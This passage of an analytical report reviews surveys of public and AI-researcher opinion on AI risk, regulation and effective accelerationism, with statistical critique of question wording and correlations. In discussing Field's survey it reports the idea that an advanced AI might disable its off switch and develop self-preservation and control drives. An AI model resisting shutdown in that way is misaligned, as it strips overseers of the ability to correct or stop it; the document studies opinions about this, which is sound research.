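The risk statement adds to the problem because it mentions regulation and pauses. People who want AI to develop as fast as possible have to object to a pause, however dangerous they think AI is. The correlation between the two statements therefore can't show whether these people are less worried about AI or only oppose the policies.

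Real respondents don't read so literally. The ethics statement also makes a comparison, ranking bias and privacy above speculative harms, which is how critics describe the dangers in the risk statement. Yet agreement with the two statements correlated at +.49, whereas literal readers would have tended to agree with one and reject the other. Most people seem to have responded to the general tone of concern in both and overlooked the comparison. Rethink Priorities suggests that the public worries about many harms at once, unlike the advocates who specialise in one kind and disparage the others.

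This weakens the objection about wording. If people overlooked the comparison in the ethics statement, they may also have overlooked the one in the acceleration statement, and the built-in correlation would be smaller than in the invented example. But it supports another objection, that people may respond mainly to tone. Two of the three statements in the first wave are wary of AI and one is enthusiastic. If people respond mainly to tone, the −.34 may reflect only that those who like AI are less alarmed by it, which would be little evidence about accelerationism.

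The second wave included the ethics statement both with and without a comparison, which allows a direct test of the comparison's effect. The comparison lowered average agreement by 0.4 points, from 1.4 to 1.0 on a scale from −3 to +3. The version without it also correlated more strongly with the statement about danger, so people did notice the comparison.

Rethink Priorities did not run the same test on acceleration. A plain version might have read "AI development should go as fast as possible", with no mention of worry. If dropping the comparison raised agreement by the same 0.4 points, the average would move from −0.3 to +0.1, and the public would look neutral about acceleration instead of mildly opposed. The effect might not be the same size, but the headline finding could depend heavily on a few words in the question.

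Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. It pushes all the correlations upward, exaggerating the +.49 and weakening the −.34.

### Risk and the wish to slow down

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey provides a cleaner test because its questions about speed mention neither benefits nor dangers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

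The researchers averaged groups of statements into three scores:

- Perceived risk came from four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations.
- Support for a slowdown came from three: support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, with the last one reversed.
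- Support for bans also came from three: a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI.

People were more willing to support restraining AI than to predict extinction. Agreement averaged 3.86 for the statement about extinction, just below the neutral point of 4, and 5.07 for the one about harm to future generations. Support averaged 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans.

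Perceived risk correlated at .60 with support for a slowdown and at .64 with support for bans. These correlations are considerably stronger than the −.34 in Pulse, even though the statements about slowdowns and bans don't make respondents choose between speed and worry. So the wording of the Pulse statement isn't the only reason people who see less danger tend to want more speed.

Bullock and colleagues then controlled for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI systems. Perceived risk remained the strongest predictor. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk, about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, also scored about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown (0.49 standard deviations) and about 1 point higher on support for bans (0.59 standard deviations). Demographics and exposure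 to AI explained 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in policy views. Adding trust raised this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent.

The survey's opposing statements about slowing regulation help show whether people tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Support averaged 4.90 and opposition 3.40. Perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8, and these add up to 8.30, so people agreed slightly too readily with both. The excess is small, but this tendency would inflate the correlation between answers about risk and answers about bans, because all four risk statements and all three ban statements are worded in the same direction. It affects the slowdown score less because one of that score's statements is reversed.

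People who trusted AI companies and AI systems more were less supportive of slowing AI down. Once Bullock and colleagues took perceived risk into account, trust in companies no longer predicted views on bans. They suggest that this trust matters mainly because it affects how risky AI seems. Trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either kind of restraint, but it predicted more support for both once the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant.

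Political orientation did not predict views on a slowdown, though it should have if ordinary politics drove both low concern and opposition to a slowdown. Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans. This is only weak evidence about libertarians who distrust warnings that end in calls for government action, because a libertarian could choose almost any point on a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative."

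Bullock and colleagues say they could not test what causes what. Fear of AI may lead people to want it slowed, or people who dislike regulation may play down the dangers that would justify it. The link between low perceived risk and opposition to a slowdown was already strong in the survey, which ended three months before Andreessen published the Manifesto. He therefore can't have created that link by publishing it, though he may have gained readers because the link existed.

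### Hopeful people who want rules

Survey questions about daily worry, possible danger and whether AI will do good measure different things, so optimism on one does not contradict concern on another. In the first wave of Pulse, 60 per cent of adults said that they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, yet the public as a whole agreed that AI could endanger humanity. People can similarly accept that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation and seldom think about them.

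In October 2025, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise found that respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled about 1,300 adults on where they expected AI to help or harm. It polled them in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, using a panel recruited by random sampling. In the earlier poll, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm there. In the later one, 69 per cent expected AI to harm privacy and 6 per cent expected it to help.

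A survey that asked only about AI in medicine would therefore find mostly optimism, while one that asked only about privacy would find mostly pessimism. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would measure how fast people want AI to develop.

The public was much less divided on regulation. By the summer of 2026, 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 per cent thought it had done about the right amount, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. The figures were 58, 31 and 9 per cent among Republicans, and 80, 12 and 8 per cent among Democrats.

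The details of the poll don't support treating the 8 per cent as the accelerationists. People who had not used AI in the past month were the gloomiest about its effects, with 54 per cent expecting a negative impact on the country, yet 13 per cent of them said that the government had regulated too much. Only 6 per cent of heavy users, who were far more hopeful, said the same. The pattern was the same in the earlier poll. The non-users probably did not mean that AI should go faster. An accelerationist who is content with the present rules could also have answered "about right".

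Heavy users of AI are the best evidence that people can be optimistic about it without being accelerationists. Asked about its overall impact, 29 per cent expected good and 29 per cent expected harm, and in the earlier poll 72 per cent expected it to help medical research. Yet 63 per cent of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate it.

These polls show little sign of the accelerationist argument about China. Only 5 per cent of people expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, 43 per cent expected a negative one, and 30 per cent were unsure. The question is ambiguous, though. People could answer "negative" because they fear China will win the race and want the United States to speed up, or because they fear the race itself and want both countries to slow down.

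The age pattern is also less settled than Pulse suggests. In early 2025, Pulse found that the youngest adults were among the few groups with a slightly favourable view of acceleration. In the summer of 2026, 47 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over, and 74 per cent of the younger group wanted more regulation. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, or young people may like fast progress in general but dislike what they expect AI to do to them. The age brackets also differ, since Pulse reported people aged 18 to 24 separately.

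### Changes over time

Public concern about AI rose as accelerationist ideas spread. It might have fallen if accelerationists had persuaded much of the public, though it might also have risen further without them. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how much they worried about AI in April 2023, six months before the Manifesto. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 per cent then to 19 per cent by the summer of 2024, while the share who worried a lot rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Worry barely changed between then and early 2025.

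Agreement with acceleration rose very slightly between the two waves of Pulse. But Pulse began nine months after the Manifesto, so it has no data from before it for comparison. Rethink Priorities had wanted to run the survey monthly to match changes in opinion to particular events, but gave this up when its funding changed.

In earlier research, Rethink Priorities asked people about the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Moss recalled that those who agreed with it cited warnings from technology experts, films such as *Terminator*, and their own impression that AI was learning faster than people could handle. People don't always know where their opinions come from, but these answers suggest that expert warnings reached at least some of the public.

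*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) comes closer to the continuous record that Rethink Priorities wanted. Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, built an automated system that asks American adults every day whether they support further AI development. By 31 May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 respondents, or about 11 people per estimate. A single day's estimate is almost useless alone because its margin of error is around 30 percentage points. Pooling a month of answers would reduce the margin to about five points, enough to detect a large shift after a major event but not a small one. The question also concerns whether development should continue, and a supporter could want it to continue slowly.

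Because 1,241 people answered both Annenberg polls, the polls also show how individuals' views changed. These people's expectations of AI's overall impact in the spring and in the summer had a correlation of .64, which shows that they were not simply guessing. Over those four months, their opposition to building new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. By the summer, 61 per cent of adults were opposed and 14 per cent were in favour.

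Data centres supply the computing power that faster development requires, so this is a shift against acceleration in practice. But the share of the same people who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. Some may have objected to the noise or the electricity bills rather than to the technology. Support for building AI quickly can evidently change a lot while people's view of its dangers stays the same, and a pollster who asked only about risk would have missed the change.

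## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers are more likely than the public to have come across accelerationist arguments, and their work helps determine how fast AI advances. In three surveys, researchers said what pace they would prefer. None of the surveys reported separate results for followers of effective accelerationism, so they too can only show how opinions about speed relate to opinions about risk.

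### The pace researchers prefer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team ran the survey for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, the month Andreessen published the Manifesto. In one question, they asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future.

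O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked how far respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". The percentages below come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts on when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

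| Survey | Wanted speed | Wanted restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 16% much faster, 23% somewhat faster | 30% somewhat slower, 5% much slower |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 29% agreed with "as quickly as possible" | About 40% disagreed |
| Field | 23% as fast as possible, 28% soon | 42% eventually but not soon, 7% never |

Between 16 and 29 per cent of researchers chose the fastest option available. These figures are better read as upper limits on the share of accelerationists than as estimates of it, because no question covered whether restraint is the greater harm, and someone who wants AI as quickly as possible may also want strict safety tests. The Manifesto can't have had much influence on the 39 per cent who wanted faster progress in October 2023, because it had only just appeared, or had not yet appeared, when they answered.

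### Field's respondents

Field ran by far the smallest of the three surveys but asked the most about why people hold their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

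The subgroups are even smaller than they look. Field lists 18 respondents from industry, 36 per cent of whom wanted AGI as fast as possible, but no whole number out of 18 gives 36 per cent, while five out of 14 does. All the percentages in Field's chart fit a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. That is close to the 87 people who Field says reached the last third of the survey. If this reconstruction is right, 20 people wanted AGI as fast as possible, the margin of error on the 23 per cent is about nine points either way, and the industry figure represents only five people.

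Before a short reading exercise, respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forty-three per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. Because these shares total 120 per cent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are smaller than people generally claim but still worth some researchers' time.

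Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, the statement closest to accelerationism. Respondents from industry were the most likely to want AGI as fast as possible, but they also disagreed most strongly with this statement, with an average score of 1.86 compared with 2.29 among academics. The groups are small enough that this difference could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that industry respondents who want AGI quickly see safety research as an obstacle.

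### Tools and agents

Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. People with the first set, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People with the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who wanted AGI sooner leaned towards the tool beliefs.

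The clearest example is the off switch. If Buterin is right about instrumental convergence, an advanced AI would have reason to disable it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while the roughly six who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. This helps explain why wanting AGI soon is linked to low concern, since someone who trusts the off switch sees little danger in building AGI early. But 3.4 is only just above the neutral point of 3, so even the respondents who wanted AGI soon were not confident.

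The two sets of beliefs don't show that people fall into two groups. Opinions can correlate even if most people hold moderate ones, and the averages for all three tool beliefs were close to neutral. The sets also don't describe accelerationists well. Andreessen compares AI to a toaster, which fits the tool beliefs. Jezos and bayeslord expect AI to be a conscious successor to humanity, which fits the agent beliefs, but they want it as soon as possible.

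If many researchers saw AI as a worthy successor, those who think AIs may deserve moral consideration should be more eager to build them. In Field's survey, 57 per cent of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Respondents' views on this had almost no correlation with the pace of AI development they preferred (−.04).

### Ideology, lack of exposure or a technical view

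Field suspects that some sceptics about AI risk have not read the research on AI safety. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −.23).

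Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the share as 21 per cent, but that includes only those who knew the concept fairly well or well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it. The remaining 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and Field doesn't separate these two groups.

A correlation of −.23 is also weak, and a handful of safety researchers may account for much of it. They know the concepts because of their job, and they rarely think the risks are overstated. Mixing a small group like that into a sample produces a correlation by itself, even if familiarity and concern are unrelated among everybody else:

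correlation from mixing = p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

Here p is the small group's share of the sample, and d₁ and d₂ are its distances from everyone else on the two questions, in standard deviations. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample and averaged 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, compared with about 3.3 for the rest, a gap of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, combining the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −.18, most of the correlation Field found. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it is due to them.

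Field also does not report whether wanting speed correlates with being unfamiliar with safety concepts. Both correlate with low concern, but that does not mean they correlate with each other. Familiarity could also be a result of concern rather than its cause, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55 per cent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. So some on each side think the other would change its mind if it knew more, but neither survey tested whether teaching people more changes their views.

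The podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues suggests a technical explanation for disagreement about AI risk. They compared LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence can't be solved. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. An engineer could agree with LeCun on both questions without having any opinion about markets or the state.

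Ideology could still influence such opinions, but Field's nine statements can't show whether it does because none of them concerns markets, regulation or politics. One participant volunteered an accelerationist argument. When asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, this person complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid" restrictions while enemy nations overtook it. This argument is about competition with China or similar countries, and it doesn't depend on the writer's p(doom).

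Wanting faster AI development may not always go with low concern about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 per cent of researchers considered AGI inevitable. These researchers were more in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible than the others were, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent). Those who wanted speed and those who worried may have been different people within this group. Still, taking AGI seriously seems to make some researchers want to hurry and others more alarmed, and anyone who ignores this in a survey will misjudge how the two are related.

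### What researchers worry about

AI researchers rank the harms of AI much as the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues used a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the British public had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Researchers are therefore more optimistic mainly because they see more benefits in AI, not because they overlook the harms the public sees.

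O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and the researchers present this finding as a corrective to the attention that risk gets.

A researcher's main worry is a poor guide to their p(doom). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction, and 38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let experts on AI risk pick three concerns from a list of 24. Their answers were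 again widely scattered, but 22 per cent chose dangerous capabilities.

The written answers are more useful for finding accelerationists. Someone who thinks restraint is the greater harm might name it as their main worry, but almost nobody did. One per cent feared that progress would stall or pause. Another 4 per cent mentioned regulation, but that includes people who wanted more of it. Because the question was about AI itself, people may have been less likely to complain about governments. Still, 29 per cent wanted AI as quickly as possible, while at most 5 per cent were chiefly worried about anything resembling restraint.

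O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys ask researchers to forecast a catastrophe, as if working on AI gave them special knowledge of the future. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion article in Scientific American, similarly suggested a bias towards alarm. Grace and colleagues tried to guard against this bias by asking different respondents differently worded questions about extinction. The median answers were all 5 or 10 per cent, so the exact wording matters less than the decision to ask for a probability at all.

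The AI Impacts surveys also cover the year in which e/acc became known. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the average probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent. This fall doesn't clearly show that accelerationism influenced them, because the median stayed at 5 per cent and researchers became slightly less confident of extreme outcomes in general, including good ones. Readers persuaded by Andreessen would have thought extremely good outcomes more likely. Support for giving safety research higher priority was 49 per cent in 2016, 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023.

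### Whether argument moves them

Field's reading exercise is the only part of these three surveys that tests persuasion directly. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as the comparison because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

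Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and the passages had similar effects. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field interprets the small changes as evidence that experts have settled worldviews that resist new arguments.

The exercise was too small to show that. With 87 people split among four passages, each passage had about 22 readers. If answers vary as much as they did before the reading, comparing two groups of that size will reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which would be a very large effect for a few minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest change. None of the passages was accelerationist, so the exercise didn't test whether Andreessen's arguments would have lowered anyone's concern.

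The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much longer exchange of arguments. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had put it at 0.38 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's attempt to find out why such groups disagree. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, who worked together in April and May 2023.

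The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, far above the sceptics' estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with one of the researchers, the two sides came little closer after extensive debate. This is more telling than Field's result because the participants had weeks to hear and answer each other's best arguments. The groups barely converged even though people chosen for their extreme opinions tend to look more moderate when they answer again, as some will have overstated their view the first time.

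But the Institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably the hardest to persuade. A student who has never thought about AI risk might respond differently to the same arguments. People also resist changing their minds on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars described the outcome of working with their intellectual opponents. They reported a change of belief in about 34 per cent of the answers and no change in 24 per cent, and in 41 per cent they said it was complicated.

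The sceptics were not accelerationists in any obvious sense. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, their median forecast was 30 per cent, close to the concerned group's 40. They expected gradual change, so much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about when the danger would come. Expecting slow progress is a reason to fear AI less this century, but not a reason to speed up its development.

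## Separating accelerationism from ordinary techno-optimism

Someone who tells a pollster that AI should advance as fast as possible may be an accelerationist, or may simply like new technology and agree with any hopeful statement about it. The surveys of the public and of AI researchers could not separate the two groups. If most of those who agreed were ordinary optimists, optimism may explain why people who want rapid AI progress worry less about its risks, and accelerationism may have contributed nothing.

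### Beliefs the two outlooks share

In the blog post *what is up with eacc* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, lists points that accelerationists tend to make when asked about AI risk: AI will do great things, such as curing diseases; this is an exciting time to be alive; it is good to understand the world and build things that improve it; and technology has generally been good in the past. Grace observes that people who work on AI safety widely agree with all of this, so holding these beliefs does not make someone an accelerationist.

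The overlap extends to views of the distant future. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay by a critic of both movements, compares e/acc with longtermism, the branch of effective altruism that gives great weight to future generations. Both movements want civilisation to grow and spread into space, and both think this will probably require AGI. They also share a fear of stagnation. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has warned that technological stagnation could make extinction more likely, and Verdon writes that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth". The critic imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, with the two movements an inch apart and the field of AI ethics three feet away.

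The map is a good guide to the two movements' hopes but not to their policies. People who agree about where civilisation should be in a million years can still disagree completely about whether a company should train its next model.

### Beliefs that only accelerationism adds

A techno-optimist would welcome faster progress, while an accelerationist thinks people have a duty to bring it about. Verdon bases this duty on his physics. In Truthdig's reconstruction of his argument, AGI is probably the best way for civilisation to capture more energy. Andreessen bases it on the deaths that delay would cause.

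Accelerationists also consider restraint the main danger. In Verdon's words, "deceleration is the real killer". A techno-optimist may oppose a particular rule because officials drafted it badly and support a better one, but an accelerationist objects to slowing down in itself, however well the rule is drafted.

Accelerationists also tend to distrust anyone who would slow AI down, and call such people "doomers" and "decels". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in its September 2026 guide to the debate, *Doomers and boosters*, that they speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuse its members of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This distrust isn't essential to accelerationism. Andreessen, for example, accepts that some campaigners for regulation, whom he calls "Baptists", are sincere.

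These criteria should not include a low estimate of AI risk, though many writers include it. Truthdig treats it as the most significant difference between accelerationists and effective altruists, and quotes Verdon's estimate that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) also describes effective accelerationists as minimising critics' safety concerns. Researchers who define accelerationists this way will find that they think the risk is low, whether or not accelerationism influenced their views. To test for that influence, researchers need a definition that leaves out beliefs about the size of the risk.

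### Four invented respondents

Suppose a pollster interviews four people, all of whom expect AI to bring large benefits.

| | Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | Do people have a duty to speed AI up? | Would slowing AI do more harm than good? | Should the law require safety tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | Under 1% | No | Unsure | Unsure |
| Carla | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
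| Dan | Under 1% | Yes | Yes | No |

A techno-optimist need not be an accelerationist. Ana, for example, is a doctor who hopes that AI will discover new drugs. She also thinks it could cause a catastrophe, because an AI that can design a cure might also be able to design a pathogen, and she wants the government to test the most powerful systems. Ben, another techno-optimist, isn't an accelerationist either. He likes AI, sees little danger in it and has never thought about how fast it should develop.

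Carla fears a catastrophe as much as Ana does. But she thinks regulators would make one more likely by leaving AI in the hands of a few large companies. Dan holds roughly Andreessen's views. Carla and Dan are both accelerationists, although a pollster who asked only for their p(doom) would put Carla with Ana and Dan with Ben. A pollster who asked only about benefits would get the same answer from all four.

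Ana's combination of views exists in real life. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls his own view cautious optimism. He compares the stakes of AI to those of climate change and wants "smart regulation". Other people fit none of the four profiles. One commenter on Grace's post opposed banning technology whatever the consequences, but was not an optimist and thought there might be major catastrophes. This person also approved of safety research, tolerated some safety rules, and chose the label "pro-AI" over e/acc.

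### What the attitude scales measure

Psychologists have developed several questionnaires on attitudes to AI. If one of them measured the beliefs that accelerationism adds to ordinary techno-optimism, researchers could compare accelerationists with people who are equally hopeful but don't share those beliefs.

In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) tested a 20-statement scale on 304 British adults. Twelve statements are positive, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and eight are negative, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". The researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, so a high score on either subscale means a favourable attitude. None of the statements concerns the speed of development, regulation or people who want regulation, so Ben and Dan could give identical answers to all of them.

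Participants agreed that AI has many beneficial applications (an average of 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 5) but were almost exactly neutral about whether it is dangerous. The two subscales correlated at only .40, so differences in hope accounted for about 16 per cent of the differences in worry. This supports the advice of the scale's creators, reported in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, against adding everything up into a single score.

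Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach in *Attitudes Towards AI*. Their 12-item scale, ATTARI-12, covers what people think, feel and do about AI, and gives each person a single score from aversion to enthusiasm. They argue that acceptance and fear can be seen as two ends of the same spectrum. On this scale, Ana's strong hopes and strong fears would partly cancel out, and she could score about the same as someone who has no feelings about AI.

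Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, conclude, like Schepman and Rodway, that positive and negative attitudes toward AI are distinct rather than opposite ends of one scale. They gave 96 candidate statements to 604 American adults and kept 16, half positive and half negative. Part of the separation between the two halves may come from people who agree with whatever they read. But if even some of it is real, a single score will misplace people like Ana.

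*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a study of belief in AI predictions, also used a very short scale, the AIAS-4. Its four statements are that AI will improve the respondent's life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it, and that it is positive for humanity. Both Ana and an accelerationist would agree with all four.

None of these scales was designed to measure whether people consider speed a duty or restraint a danger. In a second study, Schepman and Rodway asked participants how much they distrusted corporations, and those who distrusted them more had less favourable attitudes to AI. But accelerationists mainly distrust regulators and safety campaigners, whom the researchers did not ask about.

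A better questionnaire would need a separate statement for each added belief, such as "people who can speed up AI have a duty to do so" or "most people who want to slow AI down have selfish motives". The belief about restraint is harder to word. "Slowing AI down is more dangerous than AI itself" would require respondents to weigh the danger of AI, so the wording itself would make agreement correlate with low concern. "Slowing AI down does serious harm" avoids that comparison, and Carla and Dan would both agree with it despite their different estimates of the risk.

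### How much could general liking for AI explain?

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of Americans, agreement with the acceleration statement correlated at −.34 with agreement with the risk statement. General liking for AI is a possible confounder, since people who like AI may want more of it sooner and also see less danger in it. A partial correlation estimates how strongly acceleration and risk would still be related among people who like AI equally:

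partial correlation = (r_AR − r_LA × r_LR) ÷ √[(1 − r_LA²) × (1 − r_LR²)]

Here r_AR is the published −.34, r_LA is the correlation between liking AI and supporting acceleration, and r_LR is the correlation between liking AI and agreeing that it is risky. Rethink Priorities did not publish the last two, so their values below are assumptions.

Suppose that liking AI correlates at +.60 with support for acceleration and −.45 with concern about risk. Liking alone would then produce a correlation of −.27 (the product of the two) between acceleration and concern. Subtracting that from the actual correlation of −.34 leaves −.07, and dividing by .71 gives a partial correlation of about −.10. Most of the link between acceleration and low concern would then come from liking AI.

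Now suppose the two correlations are weaker, at +.30 and −.30. Liking AI would produce a correlation of only −.09 on its own, and the partial correlation would be −.25 ÷ .91, or about −.27. Most of the link would remain, and something else would have to explain it. Both sets of assumptions are plausible and consistent with the published −.34, so the conclusion depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

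Schepman and Rodway's scale gives a rough estimate of one of the missing numbers. Its two subscales correlated at .40, which suggests a correlation of about −.40 between liking AI and worrying about it. The scale measures general worry, not worry about catastrophe, and the data are from 2021, before ChatGPT. The table adds the −.40 estimate to the two invented cases.

| Liking and acceleration | Liking and risk | What remains of −.34 |
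|---|---|---|
| +.60 | −.45 | −.10 |
| +.60 | −.40 | −.14 |
| +.30 | −.40 | −.25 |
| +.30 | −.30 | −.27 |

With a correlation of −.40 between liking AI and risk, the link would disappear completely only if liking AI correlated at +.85 with supporting acceleration. A correlation that strong would mean the acceleration statement was little more than another measure of liking AI.

Optimism about technology in general looks like a weaker explanation than optimism about AI. In Schepman and Rodway's data, it correlated at .58 with the positive subscale but at only .22 with the negative one, on which higher scores mean less worry about AI. If general optimism correlated at .58 with support for acceleration and −.22 with concern about risk, controlling for it would weaken the correlation between support and concern only from −.34 to about −.27.

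A researcher who collected the missing data could still get the wrong answer by measuring liking for AI poorly. Suppose the true correlations are +.60 and −.45, but half the variation in scores on the liking questionnaire is random error. The observed correlations would shrink to about +.42 and −.32, and the formula would give −.24 instead of −.10. The researcher would then attribute to accelerationism a relationship that mostly came from liking AI.

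Controlling for optimism can also hide some of accelerationism's influence, because accelerationists may make people more optimistic about AI. If someone reads Andreessen, becomes excited about medical advances and then stops worrying about extinction, Andreessen has changed that person's view of risk by making them more optimistic. A small partial correlation after controlling for optimism could therefore mean that accelerationism adds nothing, or that it works mainly by making people optimistic. Isolating the effect of the beliefs that accelerationism adds to optimism would require an experiment that changed only those beliefs.

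### Jokes, badges and fortunes

Instead of using questionnaires, researchers could look for people who call themselves accelerationists. In late 2023, "e/acc" appeared in the Twitter profiles of Andreessen, Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and many less famous users. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, treats the label partly as a fashion. Twitter users joked that such labels were "pronouns for tech people", and e/acc alone had at least seven named offshoots. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the label to naming one's college in a profile. The label lets people who build technology present their work as good and claim a common enemy.

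The label began at least partly as a joke. *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a guide from the Spanish technology site Xataka, calls e/acc a deliberate parody of effective altruism. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that algorithms amplified the intensity of his online character. His posts as Beff Jezos may therefore be more extreme than his opinions. People who start using a label as a joke can also come to mean it, and a profile doesn't show when that happens.

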